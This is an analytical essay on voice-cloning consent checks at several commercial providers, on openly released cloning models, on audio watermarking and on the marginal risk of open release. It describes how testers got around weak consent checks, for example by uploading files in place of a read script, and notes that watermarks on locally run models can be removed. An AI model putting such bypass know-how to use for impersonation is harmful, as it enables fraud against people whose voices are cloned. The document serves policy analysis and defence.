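Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the assessment used a small sample and relied on what companies said about themselves, and that some companies did not answer. The test showed that unauthorised cloning was possible, but it did not measure how often it happened or how many customers the existing measures deterred. It covered only the checks at sign-up and upload, and a company with a weak consent check might still catch a fraudster later from the text they typed or the volume of audio they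 generated.

### What Speechify changed

More than a year later, a second investigation found that Speechify's checks had hardly improved. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which is dated 27 July and addressed to US attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. They opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure.

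Speechify's website now displayed a script for the speaker to read aloud, but the students found that the software accepted a recording of different words and that users could skip the script by uploading a file. The remaining safeguard was a box in which users declared that they had the right to the voice. The students cloned President Biden's voice from a speech and made the clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. Speechify also did not stop them from having cloned and ready-made voices read four typical scam scripts, including a grandchild's plea for bail money and a manager's request for gift cards.

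The complaint is advocacy, and some of its arguments are overstated. Cloning required a paid plan, and a card payment normally leaves a record, which weakens the complaint's claim that fraudsters can work without leaving a trail because an account needs only an email address. Its objection to the script is stronger. A check that doesn't depend on the answer can be worse than no check, since people who see it may believe the company has verified consent.

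Speechify has since replaced this system for developers who use its programming interface. Until September 2026, they proved consent by sending the speaker's name and email address. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the new procedure:

1. The developer requests a phrase for a named speaker. The phrase works once, only for that developer's workspace, and soon expires.
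2. The speaker reads it aloud, and the developer sends the recording with the voice sample.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks it against the phrase, and compares the speaker with the voice in the sample.
4. If both checks succeed, Speechify creates the clone and keeps the recording as proof of consent.

Speechify switched off the old method for everyone on 23 September, 58 days after the date on the complaint. It normally gives developers 12 months to adapt, but explained this exception by calling cloning without a consent check a "safety liability". The guide does not connect the change with the complaint.

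The new check is a clear improvement on a typed name, but clones made under the old rules keep working. Speechify also no longer collects the speaker's email address, so it has less information for contacting someone whose voice a customer has cloned. The guide covers the programming interface, not the website where the students ran their tests.

### The rules at OpenAI, xAI and ElevenLabs

OpenAI still screens customers before they can submit a recording. The speaker reads a fixed consent sentence, available in 16 languages, declaring that they own the voice and allow OpenAI to make a synthetic version of it. The sentence doesn't name the customer or the purpose, so a voice actor who reads it needs a separate contract to specify whether the clone is for an audiobook or an advertisement. One consent recording can cover several versions of the same voice.

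OpenAI lets all API customers create a voice from a written description, which requires no recording or consent. Customers can ask for a warm, mid-range voice with a certain accent, but OpenAI tells them not to request an imitation of a named person. Businesses can therefore get a distinctive voice without cloning anyone. A description also works poorly for impersonating a private individual, because the model has no recording of that person to copy.

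xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, offers cloning much more widely. In xAI's *Custom Voices*, the announcement of the service, the company describes two stages of verification: the speaker reads a phrase, which software transcribes as they speak, and the system then compares speaker embeddings from the phrase and the full recording.

Developers on xAI's enterprise plan can also create a voice by submitting a request with an audio file. xAI's *Custom Voices*, a technical guide with the same title as the announcement, lists no other required field and no field for a consent recording. xAI may vet these customers through its sales team or bind them by contract, but the guide describes no technical check on whose voice they upload.

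The guide also says the service is available only in the United States, excluding Illinois. xAI doesn't explain the exception, but a likely reason is that Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, which covers voiceprints. A speaker embedding may count as a voiceprint, so the consent check could create a legal risk for the provider.

ElevenLabs has different rules for its two products. For professional clones, *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* says that customers can clone only their own voice, even if another person consents. That person has to create the clone in their own account and can then share it through a private link. The speaker therefore controls the clone, rather than a customer who has submitted a recording of the speaker's consent.

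ElevenLabs gives conflicting accounts of whether instant clones require a voice check. It says on one page that both of its cloning products include one, and on another that the process for instant clones is less extensive. Its step-by-step guide, *Instant Voice Cloning*, asks customers only to confirm that they have the right and consent to clone the voice. Most likely, an instant clone needs only this declaration unless the sample resembles a protected voice. If so, little has changed for private individuals since the Consumer Reports test. Impersonators also have less need for the product with the stricter check, since instant clones already fooled many listeners in experiments.

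| Service | Who can clone from a recording | Evidence of consent | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customers whom its sales team approves | Fixed sentence and speaker match | 20 voices per organisation |
| xAI, website | Users in the United States, except Illinois | Phrase and speaker match | 30 voices per team |
| xAI, programming interface | Enterprise customers | No consent recording listed | 30 voices per team |
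| ElevenLabs, instant | Customers on a paid plan | Declaration, with a further check for protected voices | – |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Customers on a higher plan, own voice only | Timed prompt and speaker match | – |

Price hardly restricts access. In October 2026, the software company Fora Soft reported that ElevenLabs charged $6 a month for instant cloning and $22 for professional cloning.

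Checks that require a live reading also exclude some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice. xAI advertises its service for people who have lost the ability to speak, but says that customers can't use an existing recording. Someone who has already lost their speech can't read the phrase, and old recordings may be all they have. Doctors used Voice Engine to restore a patient's voice from a video for a school project, and that patient would have failed xAI's check. ElevenLabs' manual review may offer a way around this, but it takes staff time.

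### What a speaker match can prove

xAI makes a strong promise about its two checks. The announcement tells customers that "you can't clone someone else's voice", and xAI's *Clone your voice*, a sales page, says that only the speaker can do so. The same sales page invites users to upload a short recording, which sits awkwardly with the announcement's claim that pre-existing recordings don't work. The company may mean that the phrase has to be live and the sample doesn't.

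Even if both checks work perfectly, they show only that a voice produced the right words and that it resembles the voice in the sample, which falls short of the promise. The customer supplies both recordings. To learn whose voice it is, xAI would need a recording it already knew to be genuine, or some link between the voice and an identity document.

A person who sounds like the target might pass the check, and the chance depends on the threshold. Close relatives are a greater concern than strangers because they often sound alike and some have a motive to impersonate each other. A stricter threshold would block more impostors but also reject more honest customers, particularly those who recorded the phrase on a laptop and the sample in a studio. xAI publishes neither its threshold nor its error rates, so outsiders can't tell how it balanced the two risks.

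Synthetic speech is a more serious problem, since the verifier that Hong and colleagues tested let many clones through. A provider can add a detector for synthetic speech, but it may miss clones from unfamiliar systems. The strength of a consent check therefore depends on what other cloning tools an impersonator can get. But an impersonator who already has a convincing clone has little reason to make another, unless the commercial service is better or easier to use in a live call.

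ElevenLabs is more cautious about its own check, saying that verification can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the person who submits it, only that this person "was present and actively participating". The result for Resemble AI shows that even this slightly overstates what verification can guarantee.

xAI's checks still have value. They stop a casual user who has a clip of a classmate and nothing else, and they force a more determined one to find another tool or deceive the target into reading the phrase.

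### An open consent gate

Small developers may not have a team to design consent checks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, offers them a design it calls a "voice consent gate", with free code, in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025).

A language model writes two new sentences, about 20 words in all. In one, the speaker agrees to the use of their voice and names the cloning model. The other is a neutral remark about an everyday subject, such as the weather or a walk, which adds a variety of sounds. The speaker reads both into a microphone. If speech-recognition software finds that the spoken words match the sentences, the cloning model uses the same recording as its reference sample.

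Using the same recording for consent and cloning removes the need for a speaker match. If an impersonator reads the consent sentence, the system clones the impersonator's voice, not the target's. This design is possible only because current models need so little audio. It also limits the quality of the clone, since two sentences are much shorter than the minute or more that many services recommend. Hugging Face suggests that developers could instead accept other recordings the speaker has agreed to, but they would then have to show that the voices match.

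Reading the consent sentence aloud also lets speakers know that their voice is going to be cloned. A commenter on the article described getting suspicious requests for voice recordings from people they hardly knew. Another replied that it would be much harder to trick someone this way if they had to read out that they agreed to be cloned.

Hugging Face acknowledges that the gate isn't foolproof, because someone could produce the consent sentence with another speech system. It suggests adding a speaker match or evidence of where the recording came from. A more basic limit is that the code is open. The gate helps developers who want to ask for consent, and a company that hosts it can enforce it, but anyone who downloads the code and a cloning model can leave the gate out.

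### What hosting adds when a check fails

A provider that accepts an unauthorised voice can still block harmful uses of it. ElevenLabs' *Safety* says the company monitors its platform with AI classifiers, human reviewers and investigators, and in 2024 it had a classifier specifically for political content. Such a system could have caught the fake Biden message from its text alone. It would have more trouble with a fake message that asks a colleague to ring back, because the wording is harmless. Blocking scam scripts would also affect honest customers who need them, for example to train bank staff.

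Records help services trace misuse after it happens. ElevenLabs says it can trace all the audio its models generate to the responsible user, and by 2024 it required contact and payment details from everyone who used its cloning tools. OpenAI lets some customers opt out of data storage, but not when they create a voice. But a trace leads only to the account holder, who in the Biden case was the magician, not the political consultant who had hired him. A fraudster may also open an account with stolen details.

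Providers can also help others recognise their output. ElevenLabs has a public classifier for this purpose, which rated a cleaned-up copy of the robocall an 84% match with the company's technology (Fortune, 2024). Sood (2026) reported in *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* that the company began adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark, in June 2026. Investigators and social media platforms can use a watermark to identify synthetic audio, but it doesn't help a person on the phone, who has no software to detect it.

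The last step is closing the account. ElevenLabs banned the user behind the Biden audio within days, but the calls had already gone out. Closing an account is more useful against someone who plans a long series of calls. ElevenLabs doesn't let customers export their clones, so a banned customer loses the clone but keeps any saved audio and can use the original sample with another tool.

Enforcement needs staff as well as rules. Fortune reported that five of ElevenLabs' 40 employees handled moderation at the time of the robocall. The company now lets people report unauthorised use of their voice, and its *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, treats even failed attempts to break the rules as violations. The policy also applies to customers who run ElevenLabs software on their own premises under a written agreement. The company presumably sees much less of what those customers do,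 so for them the policy works more like a licence.

Stricter checks can reduce a company's sales. Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans*, a note for investors, says that the controls add friction to the most valuable use of the product. A provider that loses honest customers to a less careful competitor has a reason to keep its checks light, unless the law requires the competitor to run strict checks too.

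### Legal duties on providers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, and Fora Soft described the European rules as already in force in October 2026. A provider could meet this requirement and still clone a voice without permission, although European data-protection law might forbid that.

The United States has no equivalent federal rule. Consumer Reports (2025) pointed out in a March petition that no federal law specifically prohibited faking a person's voice without consent. An FTC rule banned the impersonation of governments and businesses, but not of private individuals. The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal right over digital copies of their voice and likeness. It was still before Congress in October 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January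 2027.

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, may already apply to careless providers. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Consumer Federation of America argues that weak consent checks meet this test, since people whose voices are cloned by customers never use the service and can't protect themselves. The group also calls Speechify's unverified script deceptive because it looked like a safeguard.

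Speechify might argue that its users chose the voices and words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for material their users provide. The Consumer Federation of America argues that a cloning service isn't a passive host, because its own model creates the audio. The distinction is persuasive, but a draft complaint can't settle it, and a court might treat the model as a tool and the customer as the author.

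State laws go further. Tennessee's ELVIS Act has treated every person's voice as their property since 1 July 2024. Afterlife AI's *ELVIS Act Explained* (2026) says that people can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised copy of their voice or distributes a tool built to clone it. The tool provision matters most to providers. A company that offered a ready-made imitation of one singer would be easy to sue, while a general cloning service could argue that it wasn't built to copy anyone in particular.

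The ELVIS Act has had little testing. The singer Dolly Parton died in August 2026, and Afterlife AI, a software company, cites a Forbes analysis that called her estate the act's first real test. The Consumer Federation of America accuses Speechify of violating the act, as well as laws against digital forgery in Pennsylvania and Washington State.

All these laws work best against companies that can be identified and located, and that have money to lose. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to The Register that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but she thought it was still worth pressing American companies to do better.

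## How openly released models change what a restriction prevents

A consent check applies only to customers of the company that runs it. Google's Gemini 3.8 speech models, for example, can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio, but only after a consent check (Constantin, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, 2026). Someone who fails that check can download a free model that needs three seconds of audio and has no consent check.

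### From VoiceCraft to VoxCPM2

OpenAI previewed Voice Engine on 29 March 2024. Eight days earlier, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin and the company Rembrand had published VoiceCraft, including its weights. VoiceCraft could clone a voice from three seconds of speech and insert words into a genuine recording. The Decoder's *Open-source voice cloning model "Voice Craft" steamrolls over OpenAI's ethical concerns* argued that a comparable free model undermined OpenAI's case for withholding Voice Engine. However, the article compared only how much audio the two models needed, not the quality of their clones.

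Zyphra released its Zonos model on 10 February 2025. The Decoder reported that Zyphra had trained it on about 200,000 hours of speech, mostly English. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software. A later Zyphra model, *ZONOS3-Mini*, available in November 2026, covers 43 languages, up from five in the original.

Resemble AI published Chatterbox in spring 2025 under the equally permissive MIT licence. The company's hosted service asked Consumer Reports' researchers for a live recording of the speaker, but Chatterbox has no such step. In *Resemble Text-to-Speech*, Resemble AI advertises Chatterbox as free of usage limits.

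Alibaba's Qwen team followed in January 2026 with Qwen3-TTS, released under the Apache 2.0 license. The larger of its two versions is a 4.54-gigabyte download, according to Willison's *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*. Willison recorded himself reading his website's "about" page, uploaded the clip to a free browser demonstration, and had the model read the release announcement in his voice. VoxCPM2, trained on more than two million hours of speech, came out in April 2026 under the same license.

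Each release also gives other developers parts to build with. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (Arata and Kurihara, 2026) describes a cloning model built from a published text model, another project's audio codec and a third project's method for controlling the length of speech. The researchers trained it on two existing collections of recordings and published it. No single developer could have stopped this by withholding a model, because the researchers could have chosen other parts.

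### How the free models compare with paid services

Most of the direct comparisons come from developers promoting their own models. Resemble AI reports that 63.75% of evaluators preferred its Chatterbox model to ElevenLabs in a blind listening test it commissioned. Zyphra said only that its Zonos model "performs well" against leading providers.

The VoxCPM team published much more detailed results. On a test in 24 languages, *VoxCPM2* gives the model a higher speaker similarity than ElevenLabs in every one. In English, where 100 would be a perfect match, the scores were:

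| Model | Access | Speaker similarity | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCPM2 | Free download | 85.4 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-TTS | Free download | 77.5 | 0.9% |
| MiniMax | Hosted service | 75.6 | 2.2% |
| ElevenLabs | Hosted service | 61.3 | 2.3% |

VoxCPM2 was less consistent at getting the words right, beating ElevenLabs in only 10 of the 24 languages. The ElevenLabs figures also seem to come from an old model, because ElevenLabs v3 did far better in Thai and Vietnamese when the Qwen team tested it later. The table therefore shows that free models have overtaken what a commercial service offered in the recent past, but not how they compare with the best service today.

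Independent testers often compare free models only with one another. Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) concentrates on open models. The hobbyist project tts-bench covers 99 models and tests 26 paid services on the same sentences, but keeps the paid services on a separate board.

An impersonator only needs a free model that is good enough to deceive, and experiments give some independent evidence that such models exist. Hong and colleagues and Gohsen and colleagues both used free systems, and many of their clones got past a speaker verifier or human listeners. Both teams fine-tuned on at least 20 minutes of speech per person, so their results apply best to targets with many recordings online and less to a private person with one short voicemail greeting.

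### What a publisher can no longer do

Publishing a model's weights removes the controls that a hosted service has, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

The publisher of an openly released model can't reliably stop someone from using it. Even a model released only to approved people tends to spread. Meta required researchers to apply for access to its first LLaMA language models in 2023, and the weights leaked quickly.

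The developer also cannot log what people generate on their own machines. Published models run on a hosting platform are a partial exception, because the platform can identify which model it is running and could help the developer monitor it. The browser demonstration that Willison used runs on such a platform, so its operator could add a consent check or shut it down, but neither step would affect downloaded copies.

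Revoking access to a released model is just as hard, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. Resemble AI counts more than 10 million downloads of its open-source tools, though far fewer people must have downloaded them, since one programmer may download the same files many times. At least one copy of the company's *Chatterbox TTS* is on Hugging Face under someone else's account.

A publisher can't enforce a licence against someone it can't identify, and many licences don't prohibit misuse. The VoxCPM team "strictly" forbids impersonation, fraud and disinformation in its guide, but the model's Apache 2.0 licence has no such ban. Resemble AI's *Chatterbox-TTS* (2025) includes a single line of advice: "Don't use this model to do bad things."

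Conditions on use can be lost when a model is released, even if everyone means well. *BanglaBox* (Ahmed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Chatterbox for Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. The studio speakers consented only to research use of their recordings, under terms that exclude commercial use. Yet the team published the recordings and the model under licences that allow commercial use. A company that downloads them could follow the licences and still break the terms of the speakers' consent.

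Publishers can still sue a known company that breaks a licence, and decide what to include in the next version.

### Watermarks on the user's own computer

Resemble AI tries to keep some control by having Chatterbox watermark its output. The watermark, called PerTh, relies on the fact that a loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time. Resemble AI's *Neural Speech Watermarker* (2023) explains that PerTh puts its signal where louder sounds will hide it, at the frequencies most common in speech. PerTh repeats the signal throughout the clip, so software can recover it from any part except silence.

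The system uses two neural networks. An encoder adds a faint pattern to the speech, and a decoder estimates whether a recording contains that pattern. During training, the developers distort the marked speech before the decoder receives it, so the decoder learns to find the pattern after compression, added noise and similar changes.

In 2023 Resemble AI claimed that its PerTh watermark could be recovered almost 100% of the time after the audio was altered. In *PerTh Multimodal* (2026), Meade, the company's director of machine learning, acknowledges that four common kinds of audio processing consistently weakened the first version, and presents a rebuilt one. But the company can't upgrade copies of its open voice-cloning model, Chatterbox, that people downloaded earlier.

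A watermark can carry a single yes-or-no signal or a longer message. Chatterbox's answer is only yes or no, so a detector can link a clip to the software but not to the person who ran it. Meade also describes a 16-bit version, which could carry something like a customer number. The decoder sometimes misreads a bit, so the operator has to decide how many bits, $k$, must match. If the decoder reads each bit correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of a match is

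$$P=\sum_{i=k}^{16}\binom{16}{i}q^{i}(1-q)^{16-i}.$$

Under good conditions, the chance $q$ that a bit matches is about 0.97, and requiring 13 matching bits catches 99.9% of marked clips. The bits read from an unmarked clip are random, so $q$ is 0.5 and about 1% of such clips match by chance. A platform checking a million genuine recordings would wrongly flag about 10,000. Requiring 14 bits reduces that to about 2,000 and still catches 98.9% of marked clips.

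Meade warns that $q$ can fall below 0.8 in some conditions. At 0.8, the formula gives a detection rate of only about 60% with the 13-bit rule. Meade says the yes-or-no version is less affected.

When users leave the watermark on, a newsroom or social media platform can recognise a Chatterbox clip without judging how natural it sounds. Many people never change a program's default settings, so the watermark should also help identify some careless impersonators. Ahmed and colleagues kept the watermark, PerTh, in their Bangla model and present it as one of their main safeguards.

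The publisher describes the watermark as applying to every clip the model generates, but that is true only for people who run the software as published. The speech model and the watermark encoder both run on the user's computer, and the publisher cannot check that the encoder ran. Other programmers may also rewrite the software. The VoxCPM guide lists several outside versions of that model, including one for Apple chips and one in a different programming language. If outsiders similarly rewrote a watermarked model, the watermark would survive only if they chose to include it.

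Kapoor and colleagues cite research by Thiel and others on how people disabled the watermark of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. Some developers instead train the model to include the mark in everything it generates. This makes the mark harder to remove, but users still have the weights and can alter them.

Even a perfect watermark on Chatterbox would not cover speech made with other free models. The VoxCPM team, for example, only recommends that users label their output. Finding PerTh, Chatterbox's watermark, is therefore good evidence that a clip is synthetic, but not finding it is little evidence that the clip is real.

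### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the danger of an open model should be measured against what people could already do without it. They call the difference marginal risk. To estimate it, a researcher has to

1. name the threat and the people behind it,
2. establish how much of this harm already happens without open models,
3. examine the existing defences,
4. find evidence of what open models add,
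5. consider how easily defences could adapt, and
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied this list to seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and found only one complete. The 2019 study of voice-cloning scams, by Ovadya and Whittlestone, was clear about the threat and its own assumptions, but made hardly any direct comparison with closed models or other technology. The study therefore didn't measure the marginal risk, so this gap isn't evidence that the risk was low. Voice cloning was also much cruder in 2019.

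The marginal risk of open models can differ greatly between kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for finding software flaws, where attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same AI. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images, because open models let people without special skills depict a particular person using ordinary devices.

Voice cloning resembles the second case because it also targets a particular person and once took rare talent. Unlike in that case, anyone could already buy a clone from a hosted service, often with only a ticked box as proof of consent. Open models add a lot of risk compared with a world without cloning, but less compared with a world that already has careless hosted services. Kapoor and colleagues insist on this kind of comparison, and warn against assuming that a closed model is safe without testing its safeguards.

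The argument has a weakness when developers apply it one release at a time, because every new model looks almost harmless next to the previous one and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the VoxCPM team's table for a standard English test, F5-TTS scores 67.0 for speaker similarity, the team's first model 72.9 and VoxCPM2 75.3. None of these steps would have changed much for an impersonator, but the whole series since VoiceCraft has changed a great deal. Even if a developer can reasonably say that its own release made little difference, it is also reasonable for a regulator to consider the combined effect of all the releases.

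Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and can't account for harms that nobody has thought of. The method can therefore inform a decision about whether to publish, but it isn't enough to settle it.

### When a restriction stops someone

A restriction stops a person from misusing voice cloning only if misuse would be worthwhile to them with the restricted tool but not with the best substitute.

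Suppose each successful fraud brings in $V$ dollars. With the restricted tool, an attempt succeeds with probability $p_r$ and costs $c_r$. With the substitute, the figures are $p_s$ and $c_s$. The restriction stops the fraudster if

$$p_rV>c_r\quad\text{and}\quad p_sV\le c_s.$$

In an invented example, the restricted tool succeeds 5% of the time and costs $5 per attempt, while the substitute succeeds 4% of the time and costs $20 per attempt. These costs include the fraudster's time and trouble as well as any payment.

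| Gain from a successful fraud | Average profit per attempt, restricted tool | Average profit per attempt, substitute | Effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $20 − $5 = $15 | $16 − $20 = −$4 | Stops the fraud |
| $1,000 | $50 − $5 = $45 | $40 − $20 = $20 | Does not stop it |

In this example, the restriction stops frauds worth between $100 and $500. Smaller frauds wouldn't be profitable even with the restricted tool, and larger ones are still profitable with the substitute.

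Better free models shrink the range of frauds that the restriction stops. If the substitute's cost falls from $20 to $5 and its success rate stays at 4%, the restriction stops only frauds worth between $100 and $125. If the success rate also rises to 5%, the restriction stops none.

A restriction can reduce harm even if it stops no one. In the $1,000 fraud example, suppose the fraudster has $1,000 to spend. The restricted tool would allow 200 attempts and produce 10 victims on average, while the substitute allows 50 attempts and produces two. But if the fraudster has enough money and only 200 people to call, using the substitute reduces the average number of victims only from 10 to eight. A well-funded criminal group is probably closer to this second case.

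Much of the work of using a free model comes at the beginning, when the user has to install it and learn how it works. Suppose that takes an evening, which the fraudster values at $100, and each attempt afterwards costs $1. With a 4% chance of gaining $400, each attempt brings in an average of $15 after its cost, so it takes seven attempts to make up for the evening. The initial work will therefore deter someone who wants to try the fraud once or twice, but will hardly matter to someone who plans hundreds of calls.

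An offender is also less likely to be caught using an openly released model, because a hosted service may keep payment details and a copy of the audio. A cautious offender might therefore run a worse model on a private computer, and a restriction on the hosted service would make no difference to that person.

### Which tools offenders choose

The test requires figures for real offenders, and the impersonation cases described earlier don't include them. The Biden robocall, the only one of those cases in which the tool has been publicly identified, took place two months before VoiceCraft came out.

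The evidence is better for images. Kapoor and colleagues describe the finding by Thiel and others that most computer-generated images of child sexual abuse came from Stable Diffusion models. Offenders had a strong reason to use an open model like Stable Diffusion, because hosted image services can block such requests. Voice impersonators had less reason to use open models when hosted services would accept a false declaration of consent. If that comparison holds, stricter checks at hosted voice services will move some impersonators to open models, and the number of refused requests would then overstate how much impersonation the checks prevent.

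### The case for open release

Researchers can adapt open models to languages that companies serve poorly, such as Bangla. It has more than 230 million speakers, but Ahmed and colleagues knew of no open system that could clone voices in the Bangladeshi form of the language. They collected 520 hours of speech from 36 speakers and used it to fine-tune Chatterbox, an open model.

Twenty-four native speakers rated the model's Bangla speech 4.56 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.76 for genuine recordings, 4.27 for Google's Bangla voice and 4.13 for Microsoft's. Clones it made from a ten-second sample scored 0.627 for speaker similarity, against 0.47 for the best of three other open systems. The developers ran these tests themselves, but they have published their recordings, model and individual ratings so others can check the results.

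A finished screen reader for blind users needs one good voice, not the ability to copy anybody's. But developers need the encoder for ordinary fine-tuning, so a release without it, like Voxtral's, would have made this project much harder. Google or Microsoft could have improved their Bangla voices themselves, but people in Bangladesh would have had to wait for a foreign company to decide it was worthwhile.

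Open models also let disabled users keep a voice permanently. People who rely on Listen Later will lose familiar voices when OpenAI retires its older models, but nobody can switch off a model on a patient's own laptop, for the same reason that Microsoft cannot recall VibeVoice.

Openly released models also let users keep their data private. A hospital can restore a patient's voice on its own computers without sending recordings to another company, and Kapoor and colleagues note that healthcare and finance organizations often have to keep data in-house. The same privacy helps impersonators hide what they do, and a publisher can't limit it to legitimate users.

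The VoiceCraft researchers argued that publishing their model would let outsiders study it, find weaknesses and develop better countermeasures. They said they were also working on watermarking and detection themselves. Detectors need examples of a system's speech because they can make many more errors on speech from unfamiliar systems. Published weights let researchers generate as many examples as they want, in any voice and with any distortion.

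A developer could help detection researchers without releasing the model to everyone, by publishing a large set of generated clips or giving selected laboratories access. Researchers could then study the model as its developer runs it, but not the altered versions that other people make after a release or a leak. Selected access also excludes researchers whom the developer doesn't know or doesn't like. Ahmed and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they couldn't compare their model directly with BnTTS, the leading earlier Bangla system, because its developers had not released the weights.

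### The case against, and the value of small obstacles

Critics of open release point out that it is irreversible, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later. The Decoder, which favours openness, cited GPT-2, a text model that OpenAI at first considered too dangerous to publish in 2019 and that free models have since far surpassed. Kapoor and colleagues add that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and found no evidence of misuse in that time. The example suggests that a delay can end harmlessly, but a developer can learn this only by waiting, which it can't do if it publishes everything on the first day.

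Voice cloning also causes harms other than fraud. Sharma and colleagues list fake sexual recordings of real people, and harassment that combines a cloned voice with leaked personal data. The person responsible may be a former partner or a classmate who wants to humiliate someone. They gain no money, so the profit calculation doesn't describe them well. They may act on impulse, and even a minor inconvenience could make them give up.

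This is the best argument for restrictions that a determined person can get around. They can still stop people who would misuse voice cloning only if it were easy. If cloning a voice took an evening of installing software instead of the click of a button, there would probably be fewer pranks and acts of spite, even if every professional fraudster carried on as before. The number prevented would have to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the arithmetic above.

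Supporters of openness can reply that the difficulty of setting up a model is disappearing anyway. Once one person packages a free model in a simple app or puts it on a website, others can use it without setting it up themselves. Qwen3-TTS already has a browser demonstration, and outside programmers have built visual tools for VoxCPM2.

This reply is less damaging than it first appears, because somebody has to run such a website and distribute such an app. A regulator can find that operator more easily than it can find every user, and the operator can add the consent checks that the weights lack. Kapoor and colleagues similarly consider it infeasible to stop general image models from spreading, but feasible and justified to crack down on versions tailored to making fake sexual images. For voices, the equivalent would be to leave the general models alone and act against sites that advertise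 clones of particular people without their consent. That would make cloning somewhat less convenient again for casual users, but would not affect anyone who already has a copy of Qwen3-TTS and knows how to use it.
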